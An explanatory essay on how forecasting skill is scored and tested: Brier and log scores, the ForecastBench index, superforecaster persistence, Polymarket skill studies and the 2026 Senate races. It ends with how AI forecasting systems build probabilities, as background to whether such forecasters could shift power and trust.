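# Would AI forecasters with a persistent edge on public information shift power and trust?

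## What a forecasting edge is and how it is measured

A probability forecast states how likely an event is to happen by some date, such as a 70% chance that a parliament passes a bill before June. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting predictions from political and economic experts and checking which came true. Most of the experts did barely better than random guessing, as Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), but Tetlock's later work found a small group of people with real skill. By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from that group on one standard set of questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Whether such systems could shift money or influence towards their owners depends on whom or what they outperform,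 and by how much.

The members of Tetlock's group are called superforecasters. The word first meant the top 2% of volunteers each year in the Good Judgment Project, his team in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Later projects have used it for people with similar records. A prediction market is an exchange where traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 62 cents implies roughly a 62% chance. An AI forecaster is a language model, usually inside a program (a scaffold) that organises its research. Cassi AI's system, for example, writes sub-questions and search queries, retrieves and filters recent material, collects forecasts from several models, and uses another model to combine them into one probability.

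A forecaster has an edge if it is more accurate than a stated baseline on the same questions at the same time. A good track record may not show an edge if any of these conditions is missing.

### Scoring a probability

Judging a forecaster takes many scored forecasts, because a single outcome can't show that a forecast of 70% was wrong. The most common scoring rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores exactly 0.25. Older work, including the Good Judgment Project's, sums the squared error over both outcomes, which doubles the score. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment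 Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that the best superforecaster of the project's second year scored 0.14 on that scale, or roughly 0.07 on the modern one.

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and any other forecast scores below 0. The rule penalizes false certainty heavily. According to the *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting platform that bases all its scores on this rule, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens scores minus infinity.

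Both rules are proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the formal condition: a forecaster's expected penalty must be lowest when the stated probability equals the believed one. For the Brier score a little algebra shows it. Someone who believes p and states f expects a penalty of

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when f = p. Someone who believes the probability is 0.8 expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 0.8, 0.17 for reporting 0.9 and 0.20 for reporting 1.0. The linear rule instead awards the probability given to the outcome that occurred. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, lists this rule as common but not proper. Under it, the same person expects 0.68 points for reporting 0.8 and 0.80 points for reporting 1.0, so exaggerating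 raises the expected score.

A proper scoring rule can fail to reward honest forecasts when only the winner gets a prize. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) describes the football prediction tournaments of the mathematics department at York and points out that, with such a prize, whoever is second or third near the end does best to gamble rather than report their real probabilities. A leaderboard where only first place brings publicity has the same flaw. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, however long the record, so anyone testing a claim should choose the rule before the outcomes are known.

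### Calibration is only half of accuracy

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, and it is easy to confuse with accuracy. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be rainy. Her Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

A second forecaster sorts the days into two equal groups, says 10% for one and 50% for the other, and rain follows at exactly those rates. He scores 0.17. The gain of 0.04 comes entirely from telling wetter days from drier ones, an ability that statisticians call resolution or discrimination. A third forecaster sorts the days identically but overstates the difference, saying 0% and 70%. She scores 0.195, having thrown away more than half the gain through bad calibration. MacKay gives the general identity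 (with the sign turned so that lower is better):

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is now the share of events that happened. It does not depend on the forecasts. Resolution is the average squared difference between f and the share of events that happened within each group of forecasts. Miscalibration is the average squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave for each group and the share of events in that group that happened.

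Calibration is the less scarce of the two abilities. Anyone with the third forecaster's record could correct her forecasts by reading her "70%" as 50%, but no such correction would help the first forecaster, because her forecasts contain no information about which days are wet. A claim that an AI forecaster is "well calibrated" is therefore weak evidence that it has an edge.

### Why a score needs a baseline

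A raw score depends heavily on the questions. A forecaster who always says 10% where it rains one day in ten gets 0.09, while one who always says 50% where it rains every other day gets 0.25. People who choose their own questions can therefore look more or less expert through that choice alone, a problem that *An IRT forecasting model* sets out to correct. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events.

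The remedy is to subtract a baseline's score on the same questions. A constant 50% is the weakest baseline, and the historical frequency is better. The other forecasters, their combined forecast and the market price are usually harder to beat. Metaculus' peer score is 100 times the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's on a question, so the scores on any question sum to zero. The Community Prediction, roughly the median of everyone's forecasts, itself has a positive peer score, because combining forecasts cancels errors and the result beats most of the individual forecasters. A forecaster with a positive peer score has therefore beaten the average participant but can still have done worse than the Community Prediction.

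A forecaster can also place well in a tournament by copying the bookmakers. MacKay was leading his first tournament with a few games left when he switched to more cautious probabilities to protect his lead. He noticed that his new probabilities were almost exactly the same as the bookmakers'. The head of department, in second place, had been submitting probabilities inferred from the bookmakers' odds throughout.

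In an example of the same situation with invented numbers, a copier submits the market price on five questions, and an analyst forecasts them independently at the same moment.

| Question | Happened? | Price, and copier | Analyst | Copier's Brier | Analyst's Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank holds rates | Yes | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.0100 | 0.0225 |
| Minister resigns by June | No | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 |
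| Ceasefire by June | No | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.0400 | 0.0100 |
| Bill passes by June | Yes | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.1600 | 0.0625 |
| Inflation above 3% | No | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.0900 | 0.1225 |
| Average | | | | 0.062 | 0.044 |

The copier's edge over the price is exactly zero, although a score of 0.062 looks like skill because it is about a quarter of what constant coin-flip odds would score. The analyst's edge is 0.018. The log score can be used to convert that edge into money. The analyst's total log score beats the price's by 0.26, and MacKay shows that this difference is the logarithm of the growth in a gambler's bank when the gambler stakes the growth-maximising fraction each time (Kelly betting). Before fees, five successive bets would have turned the analyst's $100 into about $130, while the copier would have made nothing because a forecaster who agrees with every price has no reason to bet.

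Now let the bill fail. The analyst's average becomes 0.144 and the price's 0.102, and the edge is −0.042. Five questions settle nothing.

A forecaster can also appear to have an edge because it is compared with outdated market prices. ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows entrants market prices that are ten days old by the time forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that over 3,175 resolved questions, the old prices had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the fresh ones 0.0767. Someone who copied the fresh prices would have appeared to beat the market by 0.0076 without having any information that wasn't already in its prices.

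AI systems do copy forecasts they are shown. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then the best model on those questions, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. Of its 122 forecasts, 26 matched the market price exactly. Metaculus guards against copying by hiding the crowd's forecast for an initial period on many tournament questions.

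### Reading the ForecastBench index

Much of the public argument about AI forecasting uses ForecastBench's 0 to 100 index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define it in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A constant forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, which gives an index score of 50. Brier scores of 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04 become 60, 70 and 80. The paper's superforecaster Brier score of 0.086 gives 70.7, and rounding explains the difference from the published 70.6.

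The index differs from the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is on the right side every time but scores 51. Harford gives the superforecasters' figure in October 2026 as 68.9, the score a person would get by saying 68.9% for each event that happened and 31.1% for each that didn't. After readers objected, Kučinskas and colleagues conceded that the index is not strictly proper. The distortion is small in practice because they average the Brier scores over hundreds of questions before taking the root.

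The bigger complication is that the superforecasters and the AI entries answered different questions. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, while the AI entries get new questions every two weeks. ForecastBench therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. For questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, the estimate is the Brier score of the market's forecast. For questions built from datasets, such as next month's riot count in the Philippines, a regression estimates every question's difficulty and every forecaster's ability together. In the institute's simulations, which Dominus reports, adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true ability, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores. But the institute warns that the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

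The adjustment also makes index scores from different dates incomparable. On the 57 market questions that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters' raw Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. To make the score positive, ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of the whole question pool, which was then 0.0769, and converts the sum to an index score, in this case 75.6. In April the pool's average difficulty was lower, and the same forecasts scored 80.3.

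The scores also don't convert cleanly back into error rates. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' work, converted April's market scores of 80.3 for superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI into Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059. It concluded in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the AI's error rate was about 50% larger. With August's constant and the same adjusted scores, the difference would still be 0.02, but the AI's error rate would be about a third larger.

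A score of 50 is also too low a baseline for market questions. Dominus calculates that a forecaster who submitted the market price shown in the prompt unchanged would have scored about 70.9 in August, so any forecaster who scored lower did worse than if they had copied the price.

### Edges on public information

Public information is anything an outsider could lawfully find before the forecast, such as news, official statistics, court filings and the market price. The boundary is a little unclear for expensive data. Satellite images of ports, for example, count as public if anyone may buy them, though few do. A committee member who has seen the vote has private information and can beat any baseline without forecasting skill, which raises old problems of secrecy and insider dealing. But access to secrets doesn't guarantee accuracy. Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock saying that the Good Judgment Project's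 volunteers beat a prediction market of intelligence analysts with classified access by 25 or 30 percent.

If everyone has access to the same material, a forecaster with an edge must do something different with it, and there seem to be four possibilities.

- Reading more. The decisive document may be a provincial court docket that no trader opened.
- Weighing better. Two people read the same articles about a minister under investigation, and one of them starts from how often such ministers resign within three months.
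- Acting faster. A forecaster who revises within a minute of a data release has an edge until the price catches up.
- Covering more questions. A program can follow thousands at once, including obscure ones where few people trade. This adds nothing to accuracy on any one question, but it finds more places where the baseline is weak.

An outsider can partly tell these kinds of edge apart. An edge that came only from speed disappears when the outsider scores the same forecasts against the price an hour or a day later, and giving a rival the same documents removes an edge that came only from having read them.

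### The order of the questions

Any claim that an AI forecaster will bring its owner wealth or authority depends on the answers to six questions. They are best answered in order, because a "no" to an early question usually makes the later ones irrelevant.

1. Is the edge real, on enough questions to rule out luck?
2. Does it last, on new questions that came after someone picked the forecaster for past success?
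3. Does it beat the market price, and not just the average participant or a panel of experts?
4. Can one party keep it, or will rivals have the same model in a few months?
5. What does it buy, in markets with limited money on the other side and in governments that may not listen?
6. Who can check it, without having to take the owner's word?

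## Checking whether human forecasting skill lasts and who holds it

Anyone at the top of a ranking has probably had some luck, and luck doesn't carry over to the next set of questions. Researchers can therefore test for a persistent edge by ranking forecasters on one set of questions and then scoring the leaders on later ones. If the ranking was all luck, the leaders fall back to the average, but if it was partly skill they fall only part of the way, which statisticians call regression toward the mean. They have run versions of this test on volunteers in forecasting tournaments and on people who trade for money.

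### The Good Judgment Project's repeat winners

The tournament that produced the first superforecasters had four seasons of about nine months each. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes how they were chosen. Thousands of volunteers answered more than 100 questions a season, and at the end the project took the top 2% by rank. These forecasters then joined teams with only each other, where they shared information and received both team and individual scores.

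*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, by Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), reports that superforecasters as a group avoided the expected regression toward the mean two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. Kokotajlo cites Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* for the findings that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and that the correlation between one year's performance and the next was 0.65 across all forecasters. He finds the correlation impressive because these were volunteers whose effort presumably varied with fatigue and changes in their lives.

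A year-to-year correlation of 0.65 is hard to reconcile with 70% of the top 2% finishing there again the next year. If scores in the two years follow a joint normal distribution with that correlation, the top 2% in the first year average 2.42 standard deviations above the mean. In the second year they should average 0.65 × 2.42 = 1.57, and only about 27% of them should finish in the top 2% again. For 70% to do so, the correlation would have to be about 0.95.

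Some of the gap may be due to definitions, since Kokotajlo doesn't say what forecasters had to do to keep the status. With a correlation of 0.65, about 70% of the first-year group would finish somewhere in the top 12%, so a lenient rule for keeping the status would reconcile the figures. The gap would also be smaller if the distribution had more exceptional people in its tail than a normal curve does. But if the rule was strict and the curve roughly normal, something raised the superforecasters' results about 0.9 standard deviations above the level expected from their first-year scores.

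Mellers and colleagues credit superforecasters' performance to cognitive ability, task-specific skills, motivation and "enriched environments", and conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". The elite teams are the obvious candidate for what created part of their skill. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, these teams significantly outperformed all other groups, and their members were more likely to share relevant news and question each other. That comparison can't show how much the teams added, because their members were already the best forecasters when they joined. A better experiment would pick twice as many top performers as the teams need and randomly assign half of them to elite teams.

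Teamwork is probably not the whole explanation. In the fourth season, the project had superforecasters trade individually in a prediction market, while about three times as many ordinary forecasters traded in a separate market. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, found that the small elite crowds beat the larger ones in both markets and polls. Choosing accurate forecasters mattered much more than choosing between a market and a poll. Past accuracy therefore identified people who did well even outside a team, although they may have learned some of what they knew in teams in earlier seasons.

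### How many questions it takes

Tournament organisers usually want about 100 questions before they call someone skilled, because a small edge is hard to distinguish from luck on fewer. Suppose a forecaster's true edge over the crowd is 0.02 on the Brier score, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.10 across questions. After n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.10/√n. At 25 questions that is 0.02, as large as the edge itself. At 100 questions it is 0.01, so the edge is two standard errors above zero. An edge half as large would need 400 questions to reach the same threshold.

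The number of questions also limits how much persistence any study can find. A formula from educational testing, Spearman–Brown, gives the expected correlation between scores on two sets of n questions:

r(n) = n·r₁ / (1 + (n − 1)·r₁),

where r₁ is the correlation between scores on two single questions. If 100 questions a year produce a correlation of 0.65, r₁ is only 0.018. The table applies that value to other numbers of questions, assuming that everyone answers all of them and that the questions are equally informative.

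| Questions per year | Expected year-to-year correlation | Share of the top 2% who finish there again |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.21 | 6% |
| 25 | 0.32 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.65 | 27% |
| 400 | 0.88 | 54% |

The skill is the same in every row. A study with few questions will show weak persistence even if the best forecasters really are better, and a leaderboard based on 25 questions will have mostly new names at the top a year later.

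The first row is realistic. In 2018 a follow-up US tournament posed 188 questions, but its participants answered 14 on average. Its research teams also had only one season of six to eight months to find their best forecasters. One team therefore tested every volunteer's reasoning, thinking style and subject knowledge, so that it had some evidence of their skill before the first questions resolved.

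Such tests indicate skill less reliably than past accuracy does. Atanasov and Himmelstein sort the known signs of skill into five groups, roughly from strongest to weakest. Past accuracy comes first, followed by closeness to the consensus of other forecasters, which an organiser can measure before any questions resolve. Behaviour, such as how often someone updates their forecasts, is third, and psychological tests are fourth. Expertise, which includes education, professional experience and media appearances, comes last. A scored record is therefore a better guide than a job title to who holds forecasting skill.

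A tournament at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment shows how the two-stage test can go wrong. Its 60 best forecasters had almost the same standardised Brier score on their first forecasts as the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters, −0.36 against −0.37, where 0 is average and lower is better. But the institute picked the 60 using the same 150 questions it scored them on, so their score includes any luck that helped them reach the top. Another analysis avoided this problem by picking the top 100 people on the first 25 questions and scoring them on the other 125. Their accuracy held up.

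All of this evidence concerns events months away, or at most a year or two. Kokotajlo reports that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead, but he also quotes Tetlock's earlier finding that experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". A tournament record is therefore weak evidence about someone's ten-year forecasts, however many short-term questions it contains.

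### Profit is a noisy score

Prediction markets offer far more data than tournaments, and people with money at stake have a reason to try. But profit is a worse measure of skill than the Brier score, because one large bet can outweigh all of an account's other bets. Atanasov and colleagues found that rankings by market earnings were less stable from season to season than rankings by Brier score. Earnings still indicate some skill. When the project later moved its best traders to a tournament scored on accuracy, they did about as well as people it had originally picked for accuracy.

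Most of the recent evidence comes from Polymarket, the largest prediction market by trading volume, which records every trade on a public blockchain. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) analysed 588 million trades worth $67 billion and found that the top 1% of winning users took 76.5% of the profits. *Study* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that in an April version, 70.8% of users had lost money overall.

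Unequal stakes can produce a figure like the 76.5% even when no one has any skill, so the figure alone doesn't show how rare skill is. For example, 1,000 people might each make one bet on a fair coin flip, with ten staking $100,000 and the other 990 staking $100. If half of each group wins, the five big winners collect $500,000 and the 495 small winners collect $49,500, so the top 1% of winners take 91% of the gains.

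Roberto Gómez-Cram of London Business School and three colleagues tried to separate luck from skill in an April 2026 paper, *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* They used 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, sets out their method, called sign randomisation:

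1. Take an account's full history and hold fixed which events it traded, in which contracts, at what size, price and time.
2. For each event, choose the direction of the trades at random, so that a purchase may become a sale. All trades on one event move together, because buying "Trump wins" and buying "Harris loses" are really one bet.
3. Add up the profit the account would have made, and repeat 10,000 times.
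4. Class the account as skilled if its real profit beats at least 95% of the reruns.

The main analysis covers only accounts that traded in ten or more events. An account that bet $100 at even odds in each of ten events would need at least nine wins to pass the test. Eight wins would not be enough, because 5.5% of random reruns do at least that well, compared with 1.1% for nine.

A second invented account buys 20,000 contracts at 5 cents and gains $19,000 when the event happens. It also makes nine $100 bets at even odds, winning four and losing five. Its total profit is $18,900, far more than the first account could make. But it is also on the winning side of the long shot in half of the reruns, and about 37% of all reruns match or beat its actual profit, so the test classes it as lucky.

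Accounts of that kind seem to dominate the profit rankings. Only 12% of the top earners were in the skilled group, according to TodayOnChain's *Skilled Polymarket traders are a 3% minority*. About 60% of the lucky winners later began to lose, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the ‘Wisdom of Crowds’ on Polymarket*. The skilled group, 3.14% of accounts, and a few professional market makers together took a little over 30% of all gains. Almost all the rest went to winners the test couldn't distinguish from lucky ones.

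### Does the skilled minority stay skilled?

Of the accounts that passed on one set of events, 44% passed again on another, which is better evidence of skill than the 3.14% figure. That figure does not show skill by itself, because a test with a 5% threshold will always pass some accounts by chance. Nechepurenko contrasts the 44% with roughly 10% in published studies of mutual fund managers.

Those fund studies are the standard warning against trusting a track record. In 1997 Mark Carhart found that fees and exposure to well-known patterns in stock returns explained almost all the persistence in US equity funds' performance. The main exception was the worst funds, which kept performing badly. In 2010 Eugene Fama and Kenneth French compared real funds with simulated ones in which no manager had any skill, and found few managers skilled enough to cover their costs. If 44% of Polymarket's skilled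 traders really do repeat their success, prediction markets are a much better place to find lasting skill than the stock market.

There are two reasons to discount the 44%. First, Gómez-Cram and colleagues chose the second set of events at random, not by date. An account that had a profitable method for six months in 2024 and then lost it would have good results in both sets. The split shows that an account's success was spread over many events, but it can't show that it will last. Carhart, by contrast, ranked funds on past returns and then tracked their later returns.

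The test's other problem is that it can mistake luck for skill in accounts that mostly buy near-certainties. Suppose an account with no skill buys contracts at 95 cents in ten unrelated events, and the prices are fair. There is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that all ten pay out. If they do, reversing any of the trades would have lost money, so only one rerun in 1,024 does as well, and the account would pass the test as Nechepurenko describes it and be classed as skilled. It would have the same 60% chance of passing again on ten new events. Trades at extreme prices are common. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* quotes Akey and colleagues' finding that the bottom 95% of users place 56% of their trades below 10 cents or above 90 cents.

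Gomez-Cram says in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that the skilled group's trades predict future prices as well as outcomes. Buying favourites at fair prices would not predict price changes, so it can't explain everything about the group. But an unknown part of the 44% may be a trading habit that the test wrongly counts as insight.

Akey and colleagues are more cautious. They find that monthly performance is "modestly persistent", and say even this may reflect sample selection. Only accounts that trade in two successive months can be compared, and people's results may influence whether they keep trading. BeInCrypto quotes them as saying that they lack "the tools typically used to assess performance in financial markets". One such tool was Carhart's adjustment for fees and known return patterns, which has no agreed equivalent yet in prediction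 markets.

The most relevant study on skill at forecasting world events is *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026). It applied sign randomisation to Polymarket contracts on geopolitical conflicts, where one question often has a series of deadlines. It also split each account's profit into a part for knowing whether the event would happen and a part for knowing when.

For example, on February 21, 2026, a contract on a US strike on Iran by February 28 cost 20 cents, and one with a December 31 deadline cost 75 cents. Together, these prices implied a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) that a strike, if it happened by December 31, would happen by February 28. The US struck Iran on February 28, so someone who had bought 1,000 of the February contracts at 20 cents would have made $800. Fan and colleagues' formula splits that profit into $67 for being right that a strike would happen and $733 for being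 right about the timing.

By one estimate, almost no accounts have true skill at predicting whether an event will happen, while 1.4% to 3.8% have true skill at predicting when. The share with timing skill rises to between 7.0% and 10.7% among accounts that traded in at least ten series of deadlines. When the data were split by date, 22.5% of accounts with significant timing profits in the earlier half also had them in the later half, compared with 9.0% of other accounts. For profits from predicting whether events would happen, the figures were 12.7% and 6.4%.

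Those numbers are much smaller than the 44%, but they are better evidence of a lasting edge. Having fewer bets per account would also lower them, so the random split may not explain the whole difference. They still support the limited claim that a small group of traders has some lasting skill on geopolitical questions, mostly about dates, and that past success identifies its members only roughly.

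### Profits that don't come from forecasting

An account can pass all of these tests without forecasting anything. A market maker offers to buy a contract at 61 cents and to sell it at 63. When traders accept both offers, it earns 2 cents regardless of the contract's outcome. In *Wisdom of a Few?*, LeCompte reports that market makers are 0.1% of accounts in the Gómez-Cram data, counted separately from skilled traders. The two groups are hard to separate, however. Akey and colleagues find that successful traders tend to post offers and wait, while unsuccessful ones accept existing offers. In Fan and colleagues' data, the busier accounts with significant timing profits posted the order in 62% of their volume, compared with 36% for other accounts.

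Much of the 2024 election trading on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, showed little sign of a forecasting edge. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) studied these markets. Accounts with more than 5,000 trades made 79% of the volume and had the highest returns of any group, while people who traded only once had the lowest. Yet among accounts with more than 100 trades, four-fifths of the volume came from traders who held both sides of a contract, and the prices they paid proved fair on average, so on average these traders didn't know more than the market did.

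Speed accounts for some of the rest. Gomez-Cram says the skilled accounts "react to news the moment it arrives", and Nechepurenko points out that a bettor who picks up basketball injury news quickly looks the same in this test as someone with deep knowledge of geopolitics. Sports made up 42% of the markets in the data, crypto 37%, and politics less than 8%.

Inside information can also look like forecasting skill. In April 2026 US prosecutors charged an Army master sergeant, Gannon Van Dyke, with using classified knowledge of the operation that captured Venezuela's president to make about $410,000 on thirteen Polymarket trades. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that long shots in military markets won 52% of the time, which is hard to explain by analysis of public information alone.

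Insiders of this kind mostly escape the sign-randomisation test, since someone who opens an account for a single event never reaches the ten events it requires. In a separate search for them, Gómez-Cram and colleagues flagged 1,950 accounts that opened within a week before an event, traded only on that event, made at least $1,000, and then went quiet. These accounts made about $15,000 each on average, or around $29 million in total. Some will belong to new users who bet once on a big story and left. Akey and colleagues examined the most successful accounts in detail and think insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners. Inside information is therefore a serious problem in some military and political markets but probably accounts for only a small part of the overall concentration of profits.

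A profit total alone is very little evidence of forecasting skill, so a buyer of forecasts should ask for the trades behind it. Gains are decent evidence if they came from positions held for days, across many unrelated events, by a trader who made no offers on the other side.

### Sixteen Senate races

In November 2026, Good Judgment compared its superforecasters' probabilities with Polymarket's for 16 US Senate races, using forecasts from the day before the election (*Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races*, 2026). The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101. These scores assumed that the Democrat Mary Peltola would win in Alaska, and the Associated Press called the race for her on November 17 (Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, 2026).

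The comparison was fair in that both sides answered the same questions on the same day, but it contains few separate judgements. The superforecasters' lead, summed over 16 races, is 0.24, and the published probabilities for five races are enough to account for it.

| Race | Superforecasters' chance of a Democratic win | Polymarket's | Superforecasters' gain in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.09 |
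| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | 0.06 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.05 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.04 |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.02 |

The Democrat won all five. In effect, the superforecasters made one prediction, that Democrats would do better than the market implied, and it proved right five times on one night. If the Republican had won only in Iowa, the superforecasters' lead in the average score would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. If Republicans had won all five, the superforecasters would have finished about 0.03 behind.

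Statisticians can express this as an effective sample size, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of races and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. If ρ is 0.5, which is a guess, 16 races provide about as much information as two independent ones.

The two poll-based models that were most confident of a Democratic Senate also beat the markets, but The Economist's model, which rated the chamber a coin flip, scored worse than Polymarket and Kalshi. G. Elliott Morris runs one of the two successful models. Grading himself and his competitors, he reports that his model gave Democrats a 79% chance of winning the Senate, against 76% on Polymarket. His race-by-race Senate forecasts beat Kalshi's prices on 94 of the last 95 days, but those days are not independent tests because the same races supply the outcome every day. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling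 2026 U.S. House election*, concedes that very small differences in modelling could have made any of the outlets look best in the House.

Crane and Strumpf find that the markets did better two years earlier, in 2024, when they were more favourable to Donald Trump than the polls were. Kalshi's prices beat the main poll-based models nationally and in all seven battleground states, and beat The Economist's and FiveThirtyEight's models in nineteen Senate races. The markets therefore beat the main poll-based models in a year when Republicans outperformed the polls, whereas the models that beat the markets in 2026, a very good year for Democrats, were those that leaned furthest towards the Democrats. Neither result is much evidence of whether markets or models will do better in 2028. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis that found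 markets did no better than election forecasts for most of the 2026 race, but did better near the end as polls became stale.

Repeated comparisons on less closely linked questions would be stronger evidence. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Good Judgment reports that superforecasters beat the prediction markets on the same questions about central bank meetings, and that it included every day with forecasts from both. Meetings spread over many months are closer to separate tests than elections on a single night. Good Judgment is still judging its own product, so outsiders have reason to want to see the forecasts.

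### What carries over to AI forecasters

In the tournaments, volunteers with no secret information stayed ahead of other volunteers for years, so everyone having access to the same news doesn't rule out a lasting edge for a program. The market evidence is less useful here than it looks, partly because it isn't only about humans. BeInCrypto cites a Bloomberg count in which the roughly 5% of Polymarket wallets that behaved like bots made 75% of the trading volume, so some of the "skilled traders" are presumably software.

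The human figures for persistence don't transfer to AI forecasters. Volunteers get tired, change jobs or lose interest, which lowers the year-to-year correlation. An unchanged program has none of these problems, but developers change their programs all the time. If superforecasters' skill came partly from their teams, an AI forecaster's comes from its model, its search tools and the way it combines answers. A record earned with one combination is only loosely informative about the next, so it matters whether the system on offer today is the one that earned the score. Software is also much easier to copy than a superforecaster, which affects how long an owner can keep an edge to itself.

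A program can answer 400 questions in an afternoon, which would take a volunteer years. The extra answers help measure its skill only if the questions are independent. Four hundred questions about one war or one election night have the same weakness as the 16 Senate races, because a single error about the situation will affect every answer. The answers also can't be scored until the outcomes are known, which takes as long for a program as for a person.

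Selection is a bigger danger with software than with people, because variants are so easy to make. Suppose a company tests 50 versions of its forecaster on 100 questions, none has an edge over the market, and the standard error is 0.01, as in the earlier example. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 50 will appear to have an edge of about 0.022, more than two standard errors. On the next 100 questions, its expected edge is zero. An outsider who sees only the winner's record can't tell this from real skill, so the developer should say how many versions it tried, fix the chosen one, and publish its forecasts on new questions before they resolve.

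## Comparing AI forecasters with the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, Metaculus' FutureEval tournaments and the Metaculus Cup are three public comparisons that score AI forecasters on questions whose outcomes nobody knows when the forecasts are due. By the second half of 2026, the best AI systems were scoring about as well as the best humans in all three. Each comparison has its own weakness, and some of the disputes about them depend on how the AI systems work.

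### How an AI forecaster produces a probability

A language model without a search tool can give a probability, but it has no information about events after its training. Specialised systems use the model as part of a process with several steps. Cassi AI's system, the top AI entry on ForecastBench in July 2026, works roughly as follows, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The description uses an invented question: will a finance minister who is under investigation leave office within three months?

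1. Split the question. A model writes sub-questions and search queries, such as whether a coalition partner wants the minister gone, and how often ministers in this position leave within three months.
2. Search and filter. The program retrieves recent material and drops anything stale or irrelevant, such as a story about the previous minister.
3. Forecast several times. Several models read the material, and each gives a probability with its reasoning. Suppose the answers are 12%, 15%, 18%, 20% and 45%.
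4. Reconcile. Another model compares the reasoning. If the 45% came from mistaking a planned confidence vote for a lost one, this model can discount it and settle on 16%. Taking the median would have given 18%.

The institute's outline ends there, but many builders add a statistical correction for calibration. The usual one, Platt scaling, works on log odds:

logit(p′) = a + b·logit(p), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

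The builder fits a and b to the system's past forecasts. If those were too cautious, b is above 1 and the correction pushes new forecasts away from 50%. With a = 0 and b = 1.3, the 16% forecast becomes about 10%. In a synthesis of its research on AI forecasters, Metaculus (2026) reports that this correction improved their Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

Search probably matters more. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system in which the model chooses each search based on what earlier searches found. In a live test, its Brier score was 3.6 times as high without search, according to Metaculus. The rest of the scaffold helps too. In the autumn 2025 bot tournament, the top five bots with elaborate scaffolds beat the corresponding plain versions by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question, which Metaculus equates with about nine months of progress in the underlying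 models. In a survey of 39 bot makers, prize winners averaged about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for other entrants. The difference may partly reflect that people who spend more on their bots also take more care over them.

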